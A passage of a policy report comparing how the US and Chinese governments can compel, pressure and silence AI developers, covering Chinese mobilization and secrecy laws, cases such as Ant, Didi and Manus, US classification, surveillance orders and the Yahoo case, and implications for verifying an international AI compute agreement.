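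The drone maker DJI lost its first case in 2025, but in August 2026 an appeals court told the lower court to reconsider. Alibaba won a narrow injunction on October 26. It barred the Pentagon from denying contracts to companies for using lobbyists who also represent Alibaba, but left Alibaba on the list, according to *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* (Baptista and Chen, 2026).

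A company's place on the list is therefore weak evidence that it does military work, let alone that anyone forced it to. The list also omits many companies for which there is better evidence of military work. McFaul and colleagues found that most nontraditional vendors winning PLA contracts were under no US sanctions.

### Is the system as seamless as US officials describe?

Some American politicians describe fusion as a system in which every Chinese company serves the military on demand. In January 2020 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said Chinese law requires companies and researchers to share technology with the PLA. In *Moolenaar* (2025), a House Select Committee on China press release about the White House memo, Moolenaar said Alibaba "has no choice" but to hand over sensitive customer data.

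Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai, two specialists on Chinese military technology, disputed this picture in a 2021 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, arguing that US officials often treated fusion as already achieved when it was still an ambition. State-owned arms makers protected their position, approvals were slow, and private firms had trouble finding out what the PLA needed. The first Trump administration had tried to ban TikTok partly on the grounds that it was an "active" participant in fusion, but Kania and Laskai wrote in their summary for CNAS (2021) that the administration had produced little evidence of harm to national security.

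Kania and Laskai thought the danger was real, because Chinese companies had several times acquired sensitive foreign technology and secretly passed it to the military. In her testimony to a US congressional commission, *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, Kania (2023) called the strategy a consequential part of Beijing's effort to overtake the United States.

The contract data suggests that some of the obstacles have since shrunk. Hundreds of newer companies now sell to the PLA, although the larger contracts still mostly go to state-owned groups, which remain sheltered from competition for major weapons. This fits Kania and Laskai's account better than Pompeo's, because a government that could order any company to hand over its technology would have less need for tenders, subsidies and shorter license lists.

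Pompeo and Moolenaar's claim is stronger if it is about the Chinese state's power in general. The National Intelligence Law creates a duty to assist intelligence work, and officials can also influence companies through Party committees and state shareholdings. But the PLA's ordinary purchases don't depend on these powers, and military-civil fusion itself adds no legal duty.

### The compulsory reserve

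The National Defence Mobilization Law, in force since July 2010, gives the state much clearer powers over a company's property, but normally only after a decision to mobilize. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress makes that decision when China's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity or security is under threat. The president issues the mobilization order, which can cover all or part of the country. If the threat is direct and requires an immediate response, the State Council (China's cabinet) and the Central Military Commission can take the necessary measures before the Standing Committee decides, reporting to it at the same time.

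There is no public record of a national mobilization under this Chinese law. The law has a peacetime exception that allows requisition for military exercises and training under separate rules. The Pentagon can place rated orders in peacetime under the US Defense Production Act.

After mobilization begins, officials may requisition civilian resources if state reserves cannot meet the need in time. The law defines such resources as facilities, equipment, sites and other materials that people or organizations use for production, services or daily life. AI chips and servers are plainly equipment, so the law is a better basis for taking over a data center than the NIL, whose requisition article does not mention computers. Model weights fit the definition less clearly because they are files, although officials who had taken the servers might already have the weights.

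Military units say what they need, and local governments at county level or above organize the requisition. Organizations and individuals must accept it. The law exempts homes, household necessities and the facilities of institutions such as orphanages and nursing homes, but not technology companies. If a company refuses, officials can set a deadline, then force it to comply and fine it.

The state can demand work as well as property. The law's chapter on military research, production and repair requires companies to carry out the tasks they are assigned. Officials can also call up men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 for defense service, which includes supporting military operations. An order to an AI developer to adapt a model for the PLA would have a much stronger legal basis under these powers than in peacetime, though the law predates such models and does not mention them.

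Officials must return requisitioned property promptly after use and restore anything they have modified. If they can't, or if the requisition has caused direct economic losses, the state owes compensation under its own rules. A developer whose data center the PLA used for three months could claim for damaged chips. It would find it harder to recover the value of customers lost to competitors during that time, because that loss is less direct.

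## Can a Chinese AI company refuse in practice?

Chinese technology companies have refused or stalled some official demands, but the documented cases involve commercial matters such as loan data. There is no well-documented case of a private company openly refusing a Chinese intelligence agency and continuing to operate as before. Officials also need formal orders less than the law might suggest, because they can make business harder for a reluctant company in many other ways.

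### Influence inside the company

The Communist Party's constitution calls for a Party organization in any company with at least three Party members, and China's Company Law requires companies to support that organization's activities. According to Party figures, about 73% of private companies had a Party organization by the end of 2017. Its formal role in a private company is to promote Party policy and encourage the company to obey the law. It has no vote on contracts or products, whereas the Party committee in a state-owned company helps decide major business questions.

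A private company's Party committee can still make refusal harder because its members also hold other jobs at the company. Suppose an intelligence officer asks a chatbot developer in Shanghai to modify its model, and a manager wants to answer that the change is technically impossible. If the Party secretary is also the head of engineering, officials can ask the secretary, who would know whether that is true.

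The state also holds small stakes with special rights, often called golden shares. In April 2021 a state-backed company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats, which an ordinary 1% shareholder would not get. In 2023 another state-backed company took a similar stake in an Alibaba media subsidiary. One director cannot outvote two others, but can report a plan to officials before the company carries it out. Managers are therefore likely to drop plans they expect the director to oppose. These stakes are in businesses that distribute news and video, so they are weaker evidence of state influence over the teams that train AI models.

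### Permission to offer a chatbot

Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs the system. The rules exempt models not offered to the public, so the regulator has less influence over a laboratory that only does research.

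A delay could hurt a company with a popular chatbot more than a fine would. If a competitor has just released a better model, the company could lose many of its users while it waits two extra months for approval. Officials would not have to mention the earlier refusal, and the manager would have no way to prove that it caused the delay.

The regulator can also investigate a service that is already running. In September 2026 it was reportedly checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, another leading developer, had passed users' requests to Anthropic's Claude (InternetUA, *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям*, 2026). Whether or not the suspicion is well founded, a company under investigation has a strong reason to avoid a second dispute with the government, even with a different agency.

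### The loan data dispute

The best-known refusal by Chinese technology companies concerned a plan to share credit records. In March 2018 the People's Bank of China, the central bank, launched a credit scoring company called Baihang. The bank made eight financial technology companies shareholders, including affiliates of Alibaba and Tencent, and expected them to supply data on their borrowers.

In September 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and Tencent were withholding loan data from Baihang. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *China* (2019) reproduces much of the article. A Baihang employee said that only three of its eight shareholders had agreed to supply data, and a former Tencent employee said that neither Tencent nor Alibaba was sharing loan records. Both sources were anonymous. Alibaba's credit affiliate declined to comment, and Tencent did not respond.

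According to China Banking News, a Baihang executive said that Baihang was still discussing data sharing with the two companies and that its shareholders had given it "very considerable support". This doesn't directly contradict the *Financial Times*, since companies can withhold data while they negotiate, but "refusal" may make their position sound more final than it was.

The companies had good commercial reasons to withhold their data. The central bank had just ended their own credit scoring schemes, and now wanted them to give their most valuable records to Baihang, a company they did not control. Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate, supplied limited borrower information to about 100 banks and took an average of 30% to 40% of the interest on the loans it arranged, according to analysts cited by Daily Sabah. If banks could get the same information from Baihang, they would need Ant less.

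Who was asking also mattered. A Tencent employee quoted by Jao (2019) said the companies might have handed over the data if the request had come from the central bank itself rather than "this arm's-length lower-level body".

Later events only partly support that explanation. Huabei, Ant's consumer credit service, sent data to the central bank's own database from 2015 until 2018. Sources attributed the stop to changes in Ant's ownership structure (Zhang, 2021, *Ant Group Lending Platform Huabei Resumes Sending Credit Data to PBOC*). Huabei resumed monthly reports in September 2021, but did not disclose what customers bought. By then, regulators had halted Ant's stock market listing, and sharing the data was one of the changes they required, according to South China Morning Post's *Ant Group microcredit service Huabei feeds vast credit data*.

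The wider dispute continued even after a direct order. The central bank later told more than a dozen companies, including Tencent, to share data ranging from shopping records to travel history with Baihang and a second state-backed credit company, Pudao. Some companies resisted, according to Central Banking's *PBoC pushes big techs to hand over user data, report says*. China Banking News reported that platforms also kept selling data directly to banks after the central bank tried to restrict the practice, because the state-backed companies charged more.

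### What happened to Ant and Didi

Ant was about to raise $37 billion in the world's largest stock market listing when its founder, Jack Ma, criticized financial regulators in a speech in October 2020. Regulators halted the listing in early November, two days before trading was due to start. They then made Ant put its financial businesses under a holding company, open its payments app to competitors and separate its payment and lending services.

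Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023 and kept about 6.2% of the voting rights. In July 2023 regulators fined the company 7.12 billion yuan ($984 million), according to Chen and Liu (2023), in *Ant Group gets ‘very manageable’ $984 million fine*. That was less than Ant had earned in one quarter. The lost listing and the new rules hurt Ant much more. Investors had valued it at $280 billion beforehand, and it was now worth a fraction of that.

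The official grounds for Ant's fine were violations of rules on consumer protection, payments and money laundering. Regulators also had genuine financial concerns, because Ant's lending services accounted for about a fifth of Chinese banks' short-term consumer loans but Ant left most of the risk with its partner banks. Regulators' actions against Ant therefore shouldn't all be treated as punishment for withholding loan data. The timing makes it likely that Ma's speech influenced the decision to halt the listing, but doesn't establish how much.

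The ride-hailing company Didi is a clearer example of what can happen when a company ignores an informal request. It listed in New York on June 30, 2021, even though the internet regulator had reportedly suggested that it wait. Two days later the regulator opened a security review, and soon ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. The next year, Didi left the New York exchange and the regulator fined it about 8 billion yuan.

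A manager at an AI company could conclude from these cases that the legal penalty for refusing a particular request is a poor guide to how much the company would likely lose. Ant and Didi lost far more through other laws and other agencies than a company can be fined under the Data Security Law for refusing to provide data.

### Travel limits

Reports since early 2025 have described DeepSeek employees handing their passports to the company. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported, citing anonymous sources, that government agencies had begun requiring important AI specialists at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before going abroad. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* described these controls as informal.

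The government has since created a firmer legal basis for some exit bans. Rules in force since September 15, 2026 let officials impose these bans on citizens who have violated technology export rules and may endanger China's "industrial or technological security". Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, warned that officials can define such terms vaguely and adjust them easily, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

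Later that month, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. 黃 (2026) noted in *怕都跑去美國？* that this was not a complete travel ban and that it was unclear whether the rule covered every restricted employee's family.

These limits remove the option of resigning to take a job abroad, which AI researchers in most countries have, but they don't make anyone work on a particular project. A researcher who dislikes a state project can still ask for another assignment or leave the industry, but can't easily threaten to join an American competitor. An executive who is allowed to travel while their family stays behind also has a strong reason to return and cooperate.

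### Manus

Manus tried to move its business beyond the reach of the Chinese authorities. The company makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as research and coding with little supervision. It began in Wuhan and Beijing, but in the summer of 2025 it moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore and closed its Chinese operations. In December the American company Meta bought it for $2 billion.

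China's Commerce Ministry announced an investigation in January 2026. In March, officials barred two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*. The foreign ministry said it was unaware of any such ban.

On April 27 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, published a one-sentence order. The order prohibited the foreign acquisition of Manus and required the parties to withdraw, but did not name Meta, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). The commission's office for reviewing the security of foreign investment issued it without giving reasons. Such decisions are final under China's Foreign Investment Law.

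O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the order as China's first use of its investment security rules to undo a completed deal. The order referred to the Manus "project" rather than a legal entity, which the lawyers took as a sign that officials wanted to reach the Chinese technology and people behind the Singapore company. They added that technology export controls would not have let officials cancel the sale, and that a competition review would have taken longer and required published reasons.

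The parties complied. In June, while investors were planning to buy Manus back from Meta, the company was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (The Business Times, 2026). On September 1 it became independent again under its three founders. Tencent and other earlier shareholders reportedly paid Meta $2 billion for it (Caixin, *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵*, 2026). By October it was competing in China again, according to *Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset* (Yu, 2026).

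The order stopped Manus from belonging to an American company but did not make it work for the state. Still, the case is good evidence of what the Chinese government can achieve when it treats a dispute as a national security matter. Moving the headquarters, completing the sale and having a rich foreign owner did not protect Manus. Singapore did not defend the sale either. Its government said in July that nobody had broken local law and that it respected other countries' security concerns, according to a headline in Caixin.

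### Do companies ever resist?

Chinese companies sometimes resist the state. Several withheld loan data from a company the central bank had set up, and some later resisted the bank's own order. Didi went ahead with a listing that officials wanted it to delay, and Manus left the country.

There is good evidence that Chinese companies resist on commercial matters, at least for a time. They mostly do so quietly, by negotiating, sending less than officials asked for, or finding a technical obstacle. None of the companies in the loan data dispute announced a refusal, as Anthropic did in February 2026. They were also dealing with financial officials, who had to weigh their demands against the health of companies that served hundreds of millions of customers.

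Success in a dispute over loan data is weak evidence that a company could resist a security order. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told CBS in 2019 that he would firmly reject a demand to install backdoors, even if Chinese law required them. He risked nothing by making this promise, and outsiders could not test it. The Manus case is more useful because the government issued a security order, and the companies obeyed it.

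An AI developer might still be able to delay. Its engineers know the model better than any intelligence officer, so they could exaggerate how long a change would take or deliver a poor version. This would probably work better against a local security bureau than against a ministry, which could ask a state laboratory or a rival developer to check the work. Many employees would also have to give the same false account, and any of them could tell the Party committee the truth.

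### Why the public record is misleading

Outsiders hear about only some of officials' demands. When a company complies with an intelligence request, neither side has a reason to publicize it, and Chinese law makes the matter secret. A refusal is more likely to become known, because it can lead to a long dispute, visible penalties or an angry employee talking to a journalist.

If refusals become public more often than compliance does, outsiders could greatly overestimate how often companies refuse. Suppose companies comply with 190 of 200 demands from intelligence agencies and refuse the other 10. If 1% of the compliant cases and 30% of the refusals become public, outsiders will learn of about two cases of compliance and three refusals. They might conclude that companies refuse about 60% of demands, when the true figure is 5%.

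Secrecy can also hide refusals. If companies had refused ten times, and each refusal had a 1% chance of becoming public, outsiders would probably hear of none. The lack of a known refusal is therefore weak evidence that every company obeys.

Even a complete list of orders and refusals would omit cases that never became demands. An agency may choose another supplier if it expects a company to refuse, and a company may adapt its product in anticipation of a demand.

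Leaked documents are useful evidence because nobody selected them to make a company look obedient or brave. In February 2024, someone published internal files from i-Soon, a Shanghai company that hacked foreign targets for Chinese police and intelligence agencies. The files described contracts, sales efforts and employees' complaints about low pay. US prosecutors later alleged that i-Soon charged the agencies between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. At least in this case, the agencies were paying a willing contractor. But i-Soon specialized in such work, so the leak reveals little about how the agencies would treat an unwilling AI developer.

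### Commercial reasons to avoid the military

Some Chinese AI companies have good business reasons to avoid military work. Foreign customers may not trust a supplier that works for the PLA, and the United States can restrict the company's access to chips, investors and contracts. The rewards are often small by comparison, since a typical published PLA contract for AI would hardly matter to Alibaba or Tencent.

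The argument is convincing for a company that earns a lot of money abroad and can choose its customers, but much weaker for one that sells only in China or makes drones and surveillance software. Even a company with many foreign customers may only have a reason to hide its military work rather than refuse it, since customers and US officials react to what they know about.

US and Chinese policies are also reducing the commercial value of avoiding military work. A company that turns down military contracts can still be put on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Chinese agencies told Moonshot AI and StepFun, another developer, to reject American investment unless they had prior approval, and placed similar limits on ByteDance, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Quartz (2026). A developer with fewer foreign investors has less to lose by working for the PLA.

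A Chinese AI company can most easily refuse on commercial grounds when officials are offering a contract, because it can decide that the money isn't worth the trouble. If they threaten to block its next chatbot or stop its founders from traveling, the company has to weigh the foreign business it could lose by complying against the Chinese market it could lose by refusing, and most Chinese developers would find the Chinese market much harder to replace.

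## Can a firm under state orders tell anyone?

In the United States, a company can talk about a government order unless a specific law, contract or court order forbids it. In China, companies have to keep intelligence work secret even without a gag order. In both countries, a firm working on a secret state project would need its government's permission to tell a foreign government about it.

### What can silence an American company

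The Defense Production Act (DPA) has no general gag rule. A company that receives an ordinary rated order can publish it, complain to Congress or challenge it in open court. The Act's confidentiality rule for surveys binds officials, not the company that answers. A large rated order would also be hard to hide, because the company has to pass the rating on to its suppliers and will probably have to explain delays to its other customers.

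A standard clause in Pentagon contracts forbids a contractor to release even unclassified information about the work without the contracting officer's approval. A company that ignores the clause breaches its contract but doesn't commit a crime, though other kinds of secrecy are much stricter.

#### Classified contracts

Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produces it or has someone else produce it. A developer's private research therefore doesn't become an official secret just because it is dangerous. Nuclear weapons are the main exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about their design is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out alone. Congress has passed no equivalent rule for AI.

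A company that wants classified work first signs a security agreement and gets a facility clearance. A form attached to the contract specifies which parts are classified. Employees who need access must have their own clearances and sign a nondisclosure agreement that binds them for life unless the government releases them. Under the Espionage Act, leaking defense secrets can carry ten years in prison. Giving them to a foreign government to help it or harm the United States can carry a life sentence.

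Suppose the Pentagon places a rated order for a model that helps select targets, and classifies both the model's purpose and the contract's existence. The DPA still makes the order binding, but because of the classification, the developer's staff can discuss it only with people who have the right clearance and a need to know, which rules out customers, investors and most of their colleagues. If reporters ask, the company can decline to comment.

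The developer could still sue, but a judge would probably hear much of the case behind closed doors. The government could also invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence if disclosure would endanger national security. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), two contractors blamed their failure to deliver a stealth aircraft on the Navy's refusal to share secret technology. The Supreme Court held that judges could not decide whether this was true without exposing secrets, and left both sides as they were before the lawsuit. For a developer that had already handed over its model, that outcome could be much like losing.

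When officials classify information, they must set a date or event for its declassification. The usual limit is ten years, which they can raise to 25, and some records stay secret for longer. People with access to the information can challenge its classification within the government and appeal to an interagency panel. The executive order forbids officials to classify information to conceal a violation of law, but they can often point to a genuine security reason as well.

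#### National security letters

A national security letter is a written demand from the FBI for certain customer records, and it does not need a judge's approval. The FBI can demand a customer's name, address, length of service and records of whom the customer contacted from a communications provider, but not the content of messages. An AI developer could receive a letter about one of its users if its chatbot counts as a communications service.

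A senior FBI official can add a gag by certifying that disclosure might endanger national security or someone's safety, or interfere with an investigation or diplomatic relations. The recipient may still tell its lawyers and the staff it needs to comply. Since 2015, a recipient that objects can notify the government, which then has 30 days to ask a court to uphold the gag. The FBI must also review each gag when the investigation closes or three years after it opens.

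These gags used to be harder to remove. Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company in New York, received a national security letter from the FBI in 2004 and sued under the name John Doe. He could not identify himself publicly until 2010, or describe everything the FBI had demanded until 2015.

In ordinary criminal cases, prosecutors who demand a customer's records can ask a judge for a separate nondisclosure order. Both kinds of gag hide only requests for information the company already has, and neither gives the government power over a developer's models.

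#### Surveillance under section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a temporary power that Congress has repeatedly renewed, lets the government collect the communications of foreigners believed to be outside the United States. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges mostly work in secret, approves the program's general rules each year but not the individual targets. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence then send directives to communications companies, which must help in a way that protects the secrecy of the surveillance.

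In 2024 Congress extended the power to many other businesses with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, a description that could fit a data center. A company can ask the surveillance court to cancel or change a directive, and can appeal if it loses. It may tell the public how many national security demands it receives, but only in broad ranges such as 0 to 499.

A section 702 directive could make a developer hand over foreign users' chatbot conversations to the government, if the law covers its service. It would be a poor legal basis for ordering the developer to build a new model, because the developer's duty is to help collect communications.

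#### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 can silence even a company with no government contract. The Patent Office shows sensitive applications to defense agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. Disclosing it can lead to two years in prison. An order lasts a year, but the office can renew it indefinitely, and several thousand are in force at any time.

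In 1978 the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and eavesdropping service, obtained a secrecy order covering an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin. The government withdrew it about two months later, after public protests. Inventors under such orders can appeal to the secretary of commerce and claim compensation for their losses.

AI developers can mostly avoid these orders by not applying for patents. They usually protect model weights and training methods as trade secrets, so the Patent Office never sees them.

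### Yahoo's secret challenge

In 2007 the government ordered Yahoo to help it monitor certain customers under the Protect America Act, the forerunner of section 702. Yahoo refused, arguing mainly that the surveillance violated its customers' constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. On November 21 the government asked the surveillance court to force Yahoo to comply, according to ODNI's *Statement by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence*. Yahoo could not tell its customers about the order or the court case.

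Yahoo's lawyers needed security clearances, and even then the government gave the judges some documents that the company did not see until 2014. One was a January 2008 ruling on the surveillance procedures, which the lawyers thought could have helped them show flaws in how officials chose targets.

The court ruled against Yahoo on April 25, 2008. Yahoo's lawyers, quoted in Techdirt's *More Yahoo vs. The NSA*, recalled that they could not read the decision until April 29, and even then could not take notes. They received a copy on May 5, and the government wanted to know that same day whether Yahoo would comply.

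On May 9 the government asked the court to hold Yahoo in contempt. It wanted a fine of at least $250,000 a day, which would double every week, as DW's *US threatened Yahoo fines on emails* (2014) reported. The total would have grown quickly:

| Weeks of refusal | Total fine |
|---|---|
| 1 | $1.75 million |
| 4 | $26 million |
| 8 | $446 million |
| 12 | $7.2 billion |

If Yahoo had refused to comply for twelve weeks, its fines would have added up to about as much as its 2008 revenue. A developer that defied a court order under the Defense Production Act (DPA) could face similar fines.

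The court refused to suspend its order during the appeal, and Yahoo began to comply. On August 22, 2008, a higher court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, upheld the order. But it rejected the government's argument that Yahoo could not defend its customers' rights.

With the court's permission, the government showed documents from the case to other technology companies to persuade them to hand over data, according to ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*. Yahoo's competitors could therefore learn that its resistance had failed. Yahoo could not use the case in the same way, and its customers knew nothing about it.

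In January 2009 the higher court published its opinion, *In re Directives*, with Yahoo's name blacked out. Officials had told the lawyers to expect the secrecy to last 25 years. The Department of Justice's *Ex Parte Supplemental Brief for Respondent* (2008) carried a declassification date of June 2033.

Yahoo got a chance to make its case public in June 2013, when the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about the agency's surveillance programs. Within days Yahoo asked the courts to publish the case, and the government soon agreed that the company could be named. Much of the record stayed sealed until September 11, 2014, when the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review ordered its release in *In re Directives Pursuant to Section 105B* (2014). The court blamed the delays partly on the volume of documents and on officials' other declassification work. More documents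 from the lower court were released in 2016, according to Clearinghouse's *In re Directives to Yahoo Pursuant to Section 105B*.

Yahoo got a hearing before independent judges, which China's National Intelligence Law (NIL) does not offer companies. But nearly seven years passed between Yahoo's refusal to comply and the main release of documents, and the delay would probably have been much longer without Snowden's leaks. A secret order to train an AI model could stay hidden until long after the model was obsolete.

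### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

Companies may also keep quiet without any known legal order. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were each testing unreleased models when their researchers discovered weaknesses in some cryptographic methods used to secure the internet. Both companies told the US government. The talks that followed began in the summer and stayed secret for months, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026).

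On December 3 the *New York Times* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). A Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), added that Google had also paused its research and that Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

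The joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published with OpenAI on December 5 did not mention a request or a pause. The companies wrote that they had promptly reported the weaknesses and consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

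Three days later the NSA announced that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", according to *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (The Straits Times, 2026). But *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) points out that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause. The NSA's statement is therefore weak evidence against the reports. The evidence for the reports comes mostly from anonymous sources, but several news organizations reported the pauses and neither company denied them.

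The companies had their own good reasons to be discreet. Researchers who find a security flaw commonly give defenders time to fix it before publishing, and this one could have affected much of the internet. The companies wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work was done and who saw the results.

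It is less clear what would have happened if a company had wanted to publish. The NSA was considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and let the agency see important findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Under Executive Order 13526, officials could classify their own analysis of a company's discovery but would have trouble classifying the discovery itself if the company made it independently. They would probably need a contract, an export control or a new law to silence an unwilling company.

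One of Reuters' sources said some of the company's foreign cryptographers feared that a contract would lead the government to classify their work and then bar them from seeing it.

Anthropic barred customers from using Claude to find new ways of breaking widely used cryptography, and acknowledged that its safeguards might also block some legitimate mathematics. Soon afterwards, Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, warned in the essay *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (2026) that such restrictions could cripple public research. Rules like these make it harder for outsiders to repeat a company's work and discover what it is not telling them. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail anyway because foreign developers could do the same research.

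VandeHei claims more broadly that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows their release. The article compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, but it doesn't name the models or its sources. If the claim is right, the government has been influencing which models companies release, and the companies have mostly chosen not to talk about it.

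The dispute also shows that informal secrecy can fail. The reported requests involved three large companies with many employees, and journalists learned of them within weeks or months.

### What can silence a Chinese company

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, which creates the duty to assist intelligence agencies, also requires organizations and citizens to keep secret any intelligence work they know about. If officers ask a Shanghai developer for a user's conversations, its staff must keep the request secret even without a separate order. The law doesn't define what counts as an intelligence secret, so a careful manager would treat everything about the request as secret.

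#### The State Secrets Law

China revised its Law on Guarding State Secrets in February 2024, and the revision took effect that May. The law covers the economy, science and technology as well as defense and diplomacy. Officials sort secrets into three classes, which normally stay secret for up to 10, 20 or 30 years. Secrecy lapses when that period ends, unless officials have extended it.

The 2024 revision added protection for "work secrets", which don't qualify as state secrets but could still cause harm if leaked. It also covers data that becomes secret when combined. For example, a year of AI chip invoices and electricity bills could expose a military training run, even though a single invoice might reveal nothing.

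Employees with access to state secrets need approval to travel abroad. They also face restrictions for a period after leaving the job, so a researcher can't simply resign and describe the project to a foreign newspaper.

China's Supreme People's Court decided in 2001 that a person can be guilty of passing state secrets abroad even if the material was not marked secret, so long as the person knew or should have known that it affected national security. The usual sentence for giving secrets to a foreign organization is five to ten years in prison, but it can be life, or death in the most serious cases.

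#### The Counter-Espionage Law

China's 2023 revision of its Counter-Espionage Law widened the definition of spying. The definition had long covered state secrets and intelligence, and it now also covers "other documents, data, materials or items" related to national security and interests. The foreign recipient doesn't have to be a spy agency, because the definition includes other foreign organizations and individuals.

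A Chinese engineer who gave training logs to a foreign journalist or research institute could face an espionage investigation even if nobody had classified the logs. Officials would have to show that the logs were related to national security, but the law does not define that term. Companies and individuals must also keep secret what they learn about counterespionage work, including that officers have questioned them.

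#### Data for foreign authorities

Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids organizations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. If an American court demanded a Chinese developer's records, the developer would first have to ask the Chinese authorities for approval.

The ordinary fine for breaking this rule is between 100,000 and 1 million yuan. In serious cases it rises to 5 million yuan (about $700,000), and officials can close the business. The 5 million yuan maximum is ten times the highest fine for refusing to give data to China's own security agencies, so in fines alone, a company risks more by disclosing too much to a foreign court than by refusing those agencies.

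Other rules cover a wider range of foreign recipients. A company that wants to send "important data" abroad must first pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China. Since March 2024, companies have not had to treat data as important unless officials have notified them or published a description that covers it. Officials can easily do either for an AI project they want to protect.

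### How the two systems compare

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Is silence the default? | No, except for certain nuclear information | Yes, for intelligence work |
| Who can lift it? | The agency responsible, the president and sometimes a court | The agency responsible or the state secrecy authorities |
| Can a court review it? | Yes, though often in secret and with great deference to officials | Courts can review some penalties, but not whether something is a state secret |
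| Does it usually end? | Usually, but it can take 25 years or more | State secrets have renewable time limits; the NIL sets none for intelligence secrets |

The American and Chinese systems differ most on court review. The judges in Yahoo's case could have ruled against the government, and a judge did eventually allow Merrill to speak. In China, the secrecy authorities settle disputes over whether information is a state secret, and criminal courts rely on their decision. A person punished under the Counter-Espionage Law can appeal to the authorities and then sue, but would probably not get a public hearing.

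The difference in how long secrecy lasts is smaller than it first appears, because officials in both countries can keep extending it, and even a ten-year limit is much longer than the useful life of an AI model.

Individual whistleblowers have some protection in the United States, where employees of intelligence contractors can take urgent concerns to an inspector general and then to Congress's intelligence committees. China's National Intelligence Law lets people report officers who abuse their powers. Neither country protects an employee who gives official secrets to a foreign government.

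### Telling an international inspector

An American developer could generally tell an international inspector that it had received an unclassified rated order. It would have to be more careful about sharing model weights or technical details, which export controls might cover. If the work was classified, it would need the government's permission to say anything.

A treaty can provide that permission in advance. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, American companies open their plants to international inspectors, but the 1998 law that put the treaty into effect lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. If an AI agreement had a similar exception, a developer could have to turn inspectors away from its data center even if it was willing to let them in.

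A Chinese developer would also depend on its government to share data with international inspectors. Inspectors may not be "judicial or law enforcement" bodies, so Article 36 might not apply to them, but the rules on state secrets and important data still could. Article 36 also requires officials to handle foreign requests under the treaties China has joined. An AI agreement could therefore set up a procedure for sharing data, though Chinese officials would still control approvals.

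A dispute over company audits shows how such a procedure can work. For more than a decade, China prevented American regulators from fully inspecting the accounting firms that audited Chinese companies listed in New York, partly on secrecy grounds. The firms held the files but could not open them to inspectors without Beijing's agreement. In 2020 Congress passed a law that threatened to remove those companies from American stock exchanges. The two governments reached an agreement in August 2022, and that December the American audit regulator announced that its inspectors had received complete access to the firms they had selected.

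## What would deter a developer that broke an AI agreement on state orders?

If a government secretly orders a developer to break an AI agreement, domestic penalties will probably not deter the company, because the government controls most of them. Foreign governments could still punish the company, but the main deterrent would be what they could do to the state that gave the order. The likelihood that they would discover the breach and respond therefore matters more than the size of any domestic fine.

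### A secret order to exceed the cap

Suppose the United States and China have joined an agreement that forbids training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the cap in the draft by Scher and colleagues. One government then secretly orders a private developer to train a model for an intelligence agency using 10<sup>25</sup> operations, ten times the cap. The developer has 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which could finish the run in about 29 days at 40% utilization.

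In the United States, the order might be a classified rated order under the Defense Production Act (DPA). In China, state security officers might cite the National Intelligence Law (NIL).

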